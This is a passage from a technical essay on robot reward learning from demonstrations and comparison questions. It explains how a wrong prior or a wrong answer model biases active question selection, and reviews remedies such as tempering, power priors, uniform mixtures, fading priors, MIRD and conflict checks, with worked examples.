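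The bias disappeared when the learner assumed noise with a standard deviation of 1,000 instead of the true 100. The improvement was nearly identical when Sloman and colleagues kept the measurement points chosen for a noise level of 100, so better questions don't explain it. They point out that a model with a higher assumed noise level makes vaguer predictions, which overlap more with the truth.

The scoring probably explains part of the improvement. The score was the negative log-likelihood, which divides squared errors by the assumed variance, so the same wrong line's errors count a hundredth as much when the assumed noise standard deviation is ten times larger. In the example above, a learner that assumed more noise would still measure only at x = 10 and eventually settle on a slope of 10. Like lowering β, assuming more noise makes the learner less sure of a wrong answer but doesn't help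 it find the right one.

### Gamblers who feel losses more than gains

The same study includes a preference experiment, which is closer to reward learning. A simulated person either accepts a gamble, with a chance p of winning an amount G and otherwise losing an amount L, or declines it and gets nothing. The learner assumes expected utility theory, in which people value each outcome, weight it by its probability and add up the results. The simulated people instead follow cumulative prospect theory, in which people also distort probabilities and feel losses more strongly than gains. The two theories value the gamble as

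- expected utility: V = p·G^α − (1 − p)·L^α
- prospect theory: V = w(p)·G^α − Λ·w(1 − p)·L^α

Here α sets how quickly the value of money levels off, w distorts the probabilities, and Λ is the extra weight on losses, which ranged from 1 to 2. The person accepts with probability 1/(1 + e^(−V)). The learner estimates only α and starts with a flat prior over it.

The experiment used 200 randomly generated gambles and 1,000 simulations, and the learner asked 100 questions in each simulation. When the simulated people followed expected utility theory, as the learner assumed, choosing questions by information gain led to almost the same error as choosing them at random, and reached it faster. When they followed prospect theory, choosing by information gain made the learner systematically worse at predicting responses to the 200 gambles than choosing at random. A larger mismatch between the theories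 generally meant more bias, though less reliably than in the regressions.

Suppose a person has α = 0.5, counts losses double and doesn't distort probabilities. Offered an even chance of winning 16 or losing 9, they accept only 27 per cent of the time. No value of α in the learner's model predicts an acceptance rate below 50 per cent, so these refusals push its estimate down to zero. Offered an even chance of winning 9 or losing 16, they accept 8 per cent of the time, which the learner can match only with α at about 0.9. The learner's estimate therefore depends on which gamble it asks about more often, whereas with a correct model both gambles would lead it to 0.5.

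### Simulated moral choices

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) reports less one-sided results. Real moral choices, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney, motivated the study, but its simulated people choose between made-up cases described by 3 to 15 unnamed features. The learner assumes that each person judges a case by a weighted sum of its features. It picks comparisons at random, by information gain, or by a simpler rule that selects the comparison whose answer it is least certain about. Each setting had 50 simulated people, and the score was the share of 1,000 new comparisons that the learner predicted correctly.

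When people added up weighted features and answered without noise, both active methods always beat random selection. The table shows the results after 30 comparisons when people decided in some other way.

| How the person really decides | Where active selection kept its advantage | Where it lost it |
|---|---|---|
| By a short decision tree | Many features (slightly, and only with information gain) | Few features, where it was similar to random or worse |
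| By weights that depend on other features | Few such interactions | The advantage faded as interactions multiplied |
| By features the learner can't see | Few missing features | The gap narrowed as more went missing |

Keswani and colleagues class large modelling errors as neutral for active selection, because all the methods then do about equally badly. The gambling result was worse for active selection, possibly because of the number of questions. The gambling learner had one parameter and 100 questions, so random selection had time to catch up. With up to 15 features and 30 comparisons, an active learner may still benefit from learning faster, even if it would eventually settle on a slightly worse answer.

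Active selection did more harm when the person's preferences changed partway through. The answers from before the change misled the learner, much as biased demonstrations would, and the active methods used those answers to choose questions as well as to estimate the weights. With five features and a change after ten comparisons, information gain overtook random selection again within about ten more comparisons. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30, both active methods often did no better than random for the rest of the 50 comparisons, and sometimes did worse.

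Noise alone did less damage. Information gain kept its advantage when the noise affected only the final answer, but mostly lost it when the person's weights varied from one question to the next.

### A wrong starting belief and a wrong answer model

The corridor robot had an accurate model of how people answer and a wrong starting belief. The gambling learner had a flat starting belief and a wrong model of the answers. To see why this difference matters, compare the truth with any one rival:

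log-odds of the truth after n answers = starting log-odds + evidence from the n answers

Enough informative answers outweigh the starting log-odds if the answer model is right, as they could in the corridor. But a wrong answer model can make the evidence favour the rival on average, and then asking more questions increases the error.

Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell (2023), in *Knowing what to know*, studied learners with a wrong starting belief but a correct model of how people answer. In one of their tests, the learner estimated a person's ability from questions of varying difficulty. Even when its starting belief didn't match the population, its estimate approached the right ability faster when it chose its questions than when it worked through a fixed set of 31. This is compatible with the corridor example because ability is a single number, which any question of about the right difficulty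 tests, whereas a reward has several weights, and a question can leave one of them untested.

A wrong starting belief did more harm when the learner had to choose between theories of how people behave. The learner could then favour the wrong theory, and choosing questions by information gain made this worse. A theory's predictions are averages over its possible parameter values, so a wrong belief about those values distorts the predictions. For example, suppose a robot is learning whether someone cares how far it stays from people, and demonstrations have led it to expect that anyone who cares wants it to stay three metres away. If the person wants one metre and picks a one-metre run over a three-metre run, the robot counts this as evidence that they don't care.

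In *Active learning with a misspecified prior*, the economists Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017) study a learner whose belief gives the truth no probability. Their example is a seller who can set a low, middle or high price and considers two theories of demand, both wrong. At the high price, one theory predicts a profit of 1 and the other a loss of 3. The seller actually loses 1.3, which is closer to the second prediction, and gradually comes to favour the theory under which the low price is best. At the low price, the two predictions are reversed and the seller again loses 1.3, so the evidence now supports the theory under which the high price is best.

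At the middle price, both theories predict zero, so the seller learns nothing, but the actual loss is only 0.3, the best result available. An impatient seller ends up staying at that price. A patient seller, who values information more, never settles on a price. If one of the theories were true, a sufficiently patient seller would end up with the best price. Valuing information more therefore hurts this seller, though it would have helped the corridor robot, whose candidates included the truth.

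A wrong model can also lead to a lasting mistake. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) describes earlier work on "misdirected learning", in which an overconfident person's actions produce data that reinforce the wrong belief. According to *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021), a learner with a wrong model can settle on an action only if every theory that best fits the results of that action also recommends it. So a wrong theory can survive indefinitely if the actions it recommends never produce results that favour another theory.

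### Which error biased demonstrations cause

Biased demonstrations by themselves give the robot a wrong starting belief, because its model of how people demonstrate is wrong. But the robot uses a separate model to interpret comparison answers, and that model can still be right. For example, a driver who follows too closely out of habit can accurately report which ride they prefer. Questions can therefore correct the error in principle.

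In practice, a very small probability can have the same effect as zero. If the robot gives the true reward a probability of 0.001 and scores its questions against a sample of 100 candidate rewards, there is about a 90 per cent chance that the sample leaves out the true reward. In that round, the robot scores any question that would reveal the true reward as worthless, unless the question also separates other candidates. The robot can draw a new sample after each answer, but each sample has only about a 10 per cent chance of including the true reward if its probability is still 0.001.

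A missing feature causes both errors. Suppose a person likes a robot to move fast but dislikes noise, and the robot can measure speed but not noise. Fast runs are noisy, so the person demonstrates slow ones, and the robot starts out believing that the person likes slowness. It then asks for comparisons between fast and slow runs, and the person picks the slow run eight times out of ten. If the robot expects someone who likes speed to pick the fast run 90 per cent of the time, and someone who likes slowness to pick it 10 per cent of the time, those ten answers multiply the odds that the person likes slowness by 9⁶, or about 530,000. Ten more answers like these would multiply the odds by the same factor again. A comparison between two equally quiet runs would show that the person likes speed, but the robot can't look for one because it can't measure noise.

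When Mehta and Losey removed a feature from DemPref, its behaviour got worse with more answers, which fits this pattern. Restoring the feature or using a more flexible reward model would address the cause. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a simulated study of people working with robots, a linear reward model stopped improving while it still predicted more than 10 per cent of preferences wrongly. A more flexible model kept improving with the same kind of questions.

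### Rules for choosing questions with a doubtful model

Recent work on experimental design tries to make the choice of questions less dependent on the model. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) splits a learner's squared error into three parts. The first is the error of the best model in the learner's class, which no choice of questions can reduce. The second is the distance between the learned model and that best one. The third measures whether these two errors reinforce or offset each other. For the straight line with a slope of 10, the total of 333 is 157 for the best line plus 177 for the distance from it (the figures are rounded), and the third part is zero.

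Tang and colleagues multiply the information gain of each question by a factor that favours questions resembling the cases the learner will face later. When their learner fitted a straight line to a quadratic curve, this rule beat both pure information gain and random selection. Adding a term for questions where the errors might offset each other worked better still. In two other tests, locating the sources of a signal and timing blood samples, this fuller rule did best even though its questions were the least representative, so resemblance to future cases is not all that matters. Someone must tune the rule's settings, and Tang and colleagues leave automatic tuning to future work.

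*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* instead chooses the question with the best worst-case information gain, assuming that the model is wrong by no more than a fixed amount. Without that limit, the worst case for every question is that the answer has nothing to do with the unknown quantity, so all questions score zero. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) replaces the likelihood with a less strict measure of fit, both for learning and for choosing questions. It performed about as well as the standard method when the model was right and tended to do better when the model was wrong.

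None of these three papers tests a reward learner that starts from biased demonstrations.

### Mixing in random questions

Adding some random questions is simpler, and Sloman and colleagues suggest exploratory trials of this sort in their study of active learning bias. The strongest guarantee for mixing comes from survey research. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, estimate quantities such as a politician's approval rate by surveying some people and predicting the answers of the rest. Their method uses a first batch of answers to check how reliable the predictor's uncertainty is, then sets a balance between random sampling and sampling where the predictor is unsure. With enough data and a good estimate of the predictor's errors, the mixture is at least as precise as either kind of sampling alone. In a test on survey data from the 2020 US election,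 with a poorly trained predictor, sampling by uncertainty alone did worse than random sampling, and the mixture did better than both.

The guarantee depends on dividing the weight of each answer by the probability of asking for it. In the straight-line example, if the learner takes half its measurements at random and half at x = 10 without this reweighting, its slope falls only from 10 to 9.4 and its error from 333 to 249, because the measurements at x = 10 still dominate. With the reweighting, the slope returns to 7.9 and the error to 157. But if only a tenth of the measurements are random, a measurement at any other value of x must count 91 times as much as one at x = 10, which makes the estimate very noisy. Even a perfect correction gives only the best straight line, not the curve.

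Choosing questions at random also requires choosing a set to draw them from. In the gambling experiment, Sloman and colleagues drew the random questions from the same 200 gambles they used to score the learner, so the questions were representative by design. Random pairs of robot motions may not resemble the choices the robot will face. In the kitchen test by Merker and colleagues, for instance, few of the available motions stayed clear of both the cat and the stove.

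Correcting a wrong starting belief doesn't require reweighting, but the robot has to ask about the right feature. Suppose each of its ten questions has a one in five chance of being chosen at random, and a tenth of random pairs test the feature that the demonstrations got wrong. The chance that at least one random question tests that feature is 18 per cent. If half of random pairs test it, the chance rises to 65 per cent, but one answer is rarely enough to overturn a confident belief. Widening the belief about a neglected feature, as Merker and colleagues do, directs many more of the ten questions to it, provided the robot has identified the right feature.

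Random questions may be more useful as a check on the robot. A designer could ask ten and count the robot's wrong predictions. If the robot is 90 per cent confident each time and its confidence is justified, it should make about one error, and the chance of four or more is only 1.3 per cent. This check can expose a wrong starting belief or a wrong answer model. But it takes ten questions, and participants in the DemPref study answered only fifteen. Also, if only one question tests the faulty feature, the robot will probably make about two errors and pass.

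## Tempering the demonstrations and widening the belief when sources conflict

Random questions may happen to test the right feature, but they leave the robot just as confident in the demonstrations. A designer can instead lower that confidence before the first question. Tempering does this by raising the likelihood of the demonstrations to a power η between 0 and 1:

tempered prior(w) ∝ P(w) × P(demonstrations | w)^η

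P(w) is the belief before any demonstrations, and is usually flat. At η = 1 the demonstrations count in full, and at η = 0 the robot ignores them. In between, if P(w) is flat, the log-odds between any two rewards are multiplied by η, so at η = 1/2 odds of 1,000 to 1 become about 32 to 1.

If the prior P(w) is flat, tempering doesn't change which reward is most probable, because raising every likelihood to the same power keeps them in the same order. A robot that acts on its most probable reward and never asks a question would therefore behave as before. Tempering only helps because later answers can change the belief more easily and questions about unlikely rewards become worth asking.

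With three demonstrations and η = 1/3, the exponent in DemPref's formula becomes β w·(Φ₁ + Φ₂ + Φ₃)/3, so the three count as one average demonstration. Statisticians discount data from old clinical trials in the same way. According to *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials*, raising the likelihood of n₀ old patients to the power a₀ amounts to adding a₀ × n₀ patients to the new study. Setting η to one divided by the number of demonstrations makes sense if they all repeat the same mistake, but it discards good evidence if their errors are independent.

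### When tempering differs from lowering β

In DemPref's formula, which Bıyık and colleagues write without a normaliser, tempering is the same as lowering β, because only the product ηβ matters.

With the normaliser Z, which also depends on β, the two operations give different results for a single demonstration:

- tempering: exp(ηβ w·Φ) / Z(β, w)^η
- lowering β: exp(ηβ w·Φ) / Z(ηβ, w)

Suppose a person passes a bystander ten times, each time choosing between two routes whose clearance differs by 4 units, and takes the wider route eight times. With β = 1, the best-fitting weight on clearance is ln(4)/4 = 0.35, which gives the wider route a probability of 80 per cent. Halving β doubles the weight to 0.69, because a less reliable person would need a stronger preference to be this consistent. Tempering with η = 1/2 leaves the weight at 0.35 and only increases the uncertainty around it, from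 about 0.20 to 0.28.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, point out a similar difference in linear regression, where η and the inverse noise variance are interchangeable in the exponent of the likelihood but not in the factor in front of it.

The two settings suit different problems. If people make more random errors than the robot assumes, β is too high, and the evidence from Ghosal and colleagues supports lowering it. If the robot counts one repeated mistake as many independent pieces of evidence, adjusting η is the more direct correction.

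### The corridor with half the weight

In the corridor, the demonstrations favoured A over the true reward B by odds of 499.5 to 1, although under A the person doesn't mind how close the robot passes. Setting η = 1/2 reduces these odds to their square root, about 22 to 1. A and A′ then start at 48.9 per cent each, and B starts at 2.2 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

The robot still asks about speed first, because that question is worth 0.531 bits and the distance question is worth 0.053. After two "yes" answers, the speed question is worth 0.029 bits and the distance question 0.099, so the robot's third question is about distance. If it had asked about speed again and heard another "yes", the distance question would have been worth 0.100 bits, compared with 0.005 without tempering.

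The first "no" to the distance question reduces the odds against B to 2.5 to 1, and the second makes them 3.6 to 1 in B's favour. After a third "no", the robot is 97 per cent sure of B, having asked five questions in all. Without tempering, it needed seven questions to become 93 per cent sure, and only if nothing made it stop early.

The table compares three values of η, assuming that the person always gives the more likely answer and that the robot stops when no question is worth more than 0.01 bits.

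| η | Starting probability of B | When the robot first asks about distance | "No" answers needed to put B ahead | Questions asked if A is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | Never | 3, if it did ask | 3 |
| 1/2 | 2.2% | Third question | 2 | 5 |
| 1/9 | 20% | Second question | 1 | 6 |

Even mild tempering prevents the early stop, because any η below about 0.89 makes the distance question worth more than 0.01 bits after three "yes" answers. But a fixed η doesn't protect against repeated demonstrations as their number grows. Eighteen demonstrations with the same lag at η = 1/2 are as misleading as nine at η = 1.

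The last column shows that when the demonstrations are right, the robot asks two or three extra questions to confirm something it had already learned. A real reward has more features, and tempering weakens what the robot learned about all of them, so the robot may need extra questions for each. The feature-by-feature prior of Merker and colleagues avoids many of these questions when the robot knows which features the person neglected.

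Tempering the answers as well would undo the benefit. With both at η = 1/2, each "no" multiplies the odds by 3 instead of 9, so the robot again needs three "no" answers to put B ahead. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* describes this problem in a regression test where the starting belief was deliberately far from the truth. The researchers kept the new data at full weight in that test because a lower weight slows learning. In another test, a learner inferred someone's preferences from ten choices between pairs of baskets of goods. Its starting belief was sound but its model of the answers was wrong, and tempering the answers with η = 0.6 worked well.

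### Power priors in clinical trials

Medical statisticians developed tempering so that a new study could draw on an earlier, similar one. *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models* (Ibrahim and Chen, 2000) proposes a power prior, which is the likelihood of the historical data raised to a power a₀ between 0 and 1, multiplied by an initial prior. A lower a₀ suits an earlier study that differs from the new one, or one so large that it would otherwise outweigh the new data. In a simulation with 200 observations, lowering a₀ flattened the prior but hardly moved its peak.

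The choice of weight can change the result, as in their analysis of a trial of the drug AZT with 183 patients, which used an earlier trial with 823 patients as historical data. The two trials recruited different kinds of patients. When the old trial had an average weight of 0.02, the estimated effect of treatment on the log-odds of death or disease progression was −0.12, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.82 to 0.57. At an average weight of 0.53, the estimate was −0.36 and the interval ran from −0.72 to −0.01, which excludes zero. Ibrahim and Chen therefore recommend repeating the analysis with several settings rather than relying on one.

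They also allow a different power for each old study. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) reviews later methods that estimate these powers together with the rest of the model. A robot could similarly use a separate η for each demonstrator or type of controller.

Demonstrations are most like an old trial when a driver follows other cars at a one-second gap but, as a passenger, wants a two-second gap. The person's driving may then be accurate evidence about a slightly different question. With a lagging joystick, the demonstrations do concern the right reward, but the robot misinterprets them. The same formula discounts both kinds of demonstration, but they may need different values of η.

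### Generalised Bayes and the best wrong answer

Grünwald and van Ommen use tempering because the model itself is wrong. In their main example, half the data points lie exactly at the origin and the other half scatter around a flat line. The learner assumes the same amount of noise everywhere and averages over polynomial curves of up to degree 50. The flat line is the best fit among its candidates, but ordinary Bayesian updating puts more and more probability on complicated curves as data accumulate. With 100 points, a learner that tempers with η of about 0.4 predicts far better than ordinary updating does.

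Tempering works here because ordinary updating fails to settle on the best-fitting candidate, which is also the right one. With misleading demonstrations, the robot readily settles on the best-fitting reward, but that reward is wrong. Wu and Martin (2020) explain in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* that the power controls how widely the belief spreads around the best-fitting value, which in general need not correspond to anything real. In some of their simulations, the model was too wrong for any of the methods for choosing the power to repair.

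### Why the demonstrations cannot choose their own η

Wu and Martin compare four ways of choosing η from the data. Two of them show what would go wrong with repeated mistakes.

SafeBayes, the method that Grünwald and van Ommen use, tries several values of η up to 1. For each value, the learner predicts every data point from the earlier ones, with the loss averaged over the learner's belief. SafeBayes picks the value with the smallest total loss. In the corridor, each lagging demonstration is twice as probable under A and A′ as under B, so the loss at each step is a constant plus ln 2 times the probability of B. A larger η lowers that probability faster, so SafeBayes would choose η = 1 and leave the demonstrations at full weight. Grünwald and van Ommen say SafeBayes selects a small η only when the ordinary belief fails to concentrate, but nine demonstrations with the same error concentrate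 it strongly.

A method by Lyddon and colleagues could make matters worse. For a Boltzmann model with a single weight and a normaliser, the formula that Wu and Martin give for it reduces to

η = variance the model expects / variance in the demonstrations

If a habit makes the demonstrations spread only half as widely as the model predicts, η will be 4. The robot would then give the repeated mistake four times its normal weight.

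The method that did best in the comparison sets η so that a 95 per cent credible region contains the best-fitting value about 95 per cent of the time, but the best-fitting value is the wrong target when a robot's demonstrations are misleading.

The evidence about η therefore has to come from elsewhere. Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, set part of the data aside and judge each η by how well the tempered belief predicts that part. A robot could use the person's first answers as the held-out data. But the method works best with plenty of held-out data, and a robot may get only fifteen answers.

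Treating η as another unknown with its own prior also has difficulties. Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022), in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, study the case where the power η has a beta prior, from a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. If this prior is uniform and the new data agree perfectly with the old, the average of η rises only from 0.5 to 0.6, however large the new study is. Conflict can push η to zero, but slowly. Even with perfectly precise new data, a disagreement of three standard errors gives the distribution of η only a slight peak at around 0.1. The intuitive reason, Pawel and colleagues suggest, is that two data sets provide only two observations of how much data sets differ.

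*Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022) notes that the estimated power tends to be close to zero, and *ANPP* (2024) cites a proof that, for one common version of the method, it converges to zero if the old and new data differ at all. A robot that estimated η this way might discard useful demonstrations because of a small discrepancy. Pooling results from many people would provide better evidence about how much people's demonstrations usually differ from their answers.

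### A floor under every reward

Another way to limit the robot's confidence is to mix the demonstration prior with a uniform one:

mixed prior(w) = (1 − ε) × demonstration prior(w) + ε × uniform(w)

With ε = 0.1 in the corridor, the starting probability of B rises from 0.1 to 3.4 per cent, and the odds of A over B fall to 14 to 1. Unlike tempering, the mixture caps these odds however many demonstrations are added. After eighteen lagging demonstrations, they would be about 14.5 to 1, compared with 512 to 1 under tempering with η = 1/2.

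The mixture also adjusts as answers arrive, because ε is in effect the prior probability that the demonstrations are useless. Two "yes" answers about speed raise that probability from 10 to 13 per cent, and two "no" answers about distance then raise it to 84 per cent.

Its weakness is that the uniform part is spread thinly when there are many candidates. With 1,000 candidate rewards and ε = 0.1, each is guaranteed a probability of only 0.01 per cent, and a robot that scores its questions against a small sample of rewards may still miss the true one.

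### A prior that fades

Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the best settings of a system in few expensive trials, has a similar problem with expert advice. An expert may know roughly where good settings lie, or may be wrong. Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues (2022), in *πBO*, have the expert express this as a probability distribution π(x) over the location of the best setting. They multiply the usual score of each candidate setting by

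π(x)^(c/n)

where n is the number of the trial and c is how much the user trusts the expert. Suppose the expert considers one setting 100 times as likely as another and c = 2. The expert's opinion multiplies the score of the first setting, relative to the second, by 10 on the fourth trial, by 3.2 on the eighth and by 1.6 on the twentieth.

In a one-dimensional toy problem, the expert's distribution was centred well to one side of the best setting. The search started near the expert's guess and had begun to move away by the eighth trial. Hvarfner and colleagues also prove that, with a standard scoring rule, the method converges at the usual rate for any expert distribution π(x) that is positive everywhere.

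A designer could let the demonstration prior fade in the same way. With a power of 1/n in the corridor, the robot would ask about distance third, when the prior odds against B have fallen to 7.9 to 1, and a single "no" would put B narrowly ahead. But by the fifteenth question, the odds from the demonstrations would have fallen from 500 to 1 to only 1.5 to 1. The robot would then have lost most of the information from the demonstrations about any feature that the person demonstrated well but no question had tested.

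This is less of a problem in πBO, because the expert's opinion affects only which points the search tries next. The model of the system comes from the trial results and never fades. A robot could copy this by using the faded prior only to choose its questions and the full prior for everything else. It would then ask about distance early, but would still need three "no" answers to change its mind.

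### Combining two rewards that conflict

The methods described so far decide in advance how much to trust the demonstrations. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, start with two learned rewards that disagree and don't assume which one is wrong. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may be trying to impress her friends, or she may want to eat better but give in to temptation.

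Bayes' rule handles such a conflict badly when both models of Alice are too confident. Suppose one source puts a weight at −5 and the other at +5, each with a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying the two gives a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.7. The robot's belief is then narrower than either source's curve, but centred on a value that neither supports. It would be just as narrow if the sources had agreed.

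Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the robot to become less certain instead, and propose four requirements for the combined belief:

- It should include every reward that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other, in case each source is wrong about different features.
- It should include intermediate trade-offs. If Alice asks for the shortest flight but usually books the cheapest, the robot should also consider rewards that favour the flights in between.
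- If both sources lead to the same behaviour, most rewards in the belief should lead to it too.
- If they lead to different behaviours, both should be about equally common.

The first and third requirements conflict, because a robot that relies on whatever the sources agree on cannot recover when both are wrong.

Their algorithm, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), mixes behaviours instead of weights. It draws a random number b between 0 and 1 and simulates a set of trajectories, with a fraction of about b coming from an agent that follows the first reward and the rest from one that follows the second. It then finds the single reward that best explains the whole set, and repeats the process many times to produce a sample of rewards. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that each of these rewards leads to behaviour whose average features lie between those of the two sources. Under the true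 reward, following any of them is therefore at least as good as following the worse of the two sources.

MIRD meets the third and fourth requirements but not the first two. A variant, MIRD-IF, simulates agents for every feature-by-feature combination of the two rewards. It meets the first, second and fourth requirements, but only a weak form of the third. The number of combinations doubles with each feature on which the sources disagree, so eight such features give 256 combinations.

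The experiments compared MIRD and MIRD-IF with five simpler methods in a small cooking grid. The agent can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast, and no step can be undone. The agent was penalized for actions that would make any of the rewards in its belief harder to pursue later. In one test, the first source valued cake at 3 and toast at 0, the second valued toast at 3 and cake at 0, and both valued pasta at 1. MIRD made dough, which keeps both cake and toast possible. MIRD-IF left the flour alone, which also keeps pasta possible, because one reward in its belief combines the first source's zero for toast with the second source's zero for cake and so favors pasta. Which choice is right depends on whether the sources' agreement against making pasta deserves any trust.

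In another test, one source valued toast at 1 and the other valued cake between 0.01 and 0.7. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to favor toast just because its value was larger, though they sometimes did nothing. These results come from a toy grid with five random seeds.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues list question selection as one of the two main uses for such a belief, but they didn't test it. MIRD would also need some adaptation for a robot that starts with demonstrations, because it combines two finished rewards. The robot would need enough answers to learn a second reward before it could detect any disagreement. In the corridor, a reward learned from answers about speed alone wouldn't contradict the demonstrations.

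### Checking for conflict

A robot can check its demonstration prior by comparing the answers it receives with the answers it expected. In the corridor, it gives two "no" answers in a row to the distance question a probability of only 1.2 per cent, so hearing them would be a clear warning. Those two answers are 35 times as probable if the robot ignores the demonstrations as if it trusts them fully. Three "yes" answers to the speed question are only 1.3 times as probable if it ignores the demonstrations, and they differ at all only because two of the three candidate rewards favour speed.

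Selecting questions by information gain makes this check on the demonstrations much weaker. It favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict, which leaves no prediction for the answer to contradict. Testing the demonstrations requires a question whose answer the robot confidently predicts from them.

A designer could therefore reserve a few questions for checking. Suppose the robot asks the distance question once, repeats it only if the answer is "no", and reports a conflict after two "no" answers. If B is true, this check detects the error 81 per cent of the time. If A is true, it raises a false alarm 1 per cent of the time and takes 1.1 questions on average. Checking eight features this way would take about nine questions, more than half of the fifteen that participants answered in the DemPref study.

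The sensitivity analysis that Ibrahim and Chen recommend takes no questions at all. The designer recalculates the robot's belief with several values of η and looks for conclusions that change. After three "yes" answers about speed, the results are:

| η | A | A′ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.66% | 0.14% | 0.20% |
| 1/2 | 95.59% | 0.13% | 4.28% |
| 0 | 49.97% | 0.07% | 49.97% |

The robot rejects A′ at every value of η, so the answers alone support the conclusion that the person wants speed. The conclusion that the person doesn't mind how close the robot passes disappears at η = 0, so it depends entirely on the demonstrations. The demonstrations may still be right, but the designer can now see which question nobody has asked. This works even when question selection is biased, because the method detects missing evidence rather than contradictions.

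Even a clear conflict doesn't show which source is wrong. A power prior discounts the old data because the new study is, by definition, the one of interest. A robot that lowers η after a surprising answer likewise favours the comparisons over the demonstrations. That is reasonable if a stiff wrist or a lagging joystick distorted the demonstrations, but harder to justify if the person found the question confusing or would choose differently in everyday life.

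### Which remedies have faced real comparison questions

Of the forms of tempering discussed here, only DemPref's low β has been tested with demonstrations followed by comparisons, and the results don't show how much to discount a misleading demonstration. Merker and colleagues tested their feature-by-feature prior with feedback in the same order, and Ghosal and colleagues tested a fitted β with robots that could request either kind of feedback.

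The other methods have been shown to work only in other settings, if at all. Power priors come from medical trials, SafeBayes from regression, and πBO from the tuning of machine-learning systems. The basket experiment used paired choices, but without demonstrations beforehand. Mixing the demonstration prior with a uniform one, letting its influence fade, and reserving questions for a conflict check are still only proposals for this setting.

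The Fetch task, on which three demonstrations did more harm than one, would be an easy first test. With η = 1/3, the three would count as one average demonstration. If the robot then learned as fast as it did with one, overcounting would be the likely cause of the slowdown. If it still learned more slowly, the average demonstration would probably point in a worse direction than the single one, and no value of η could correct that.
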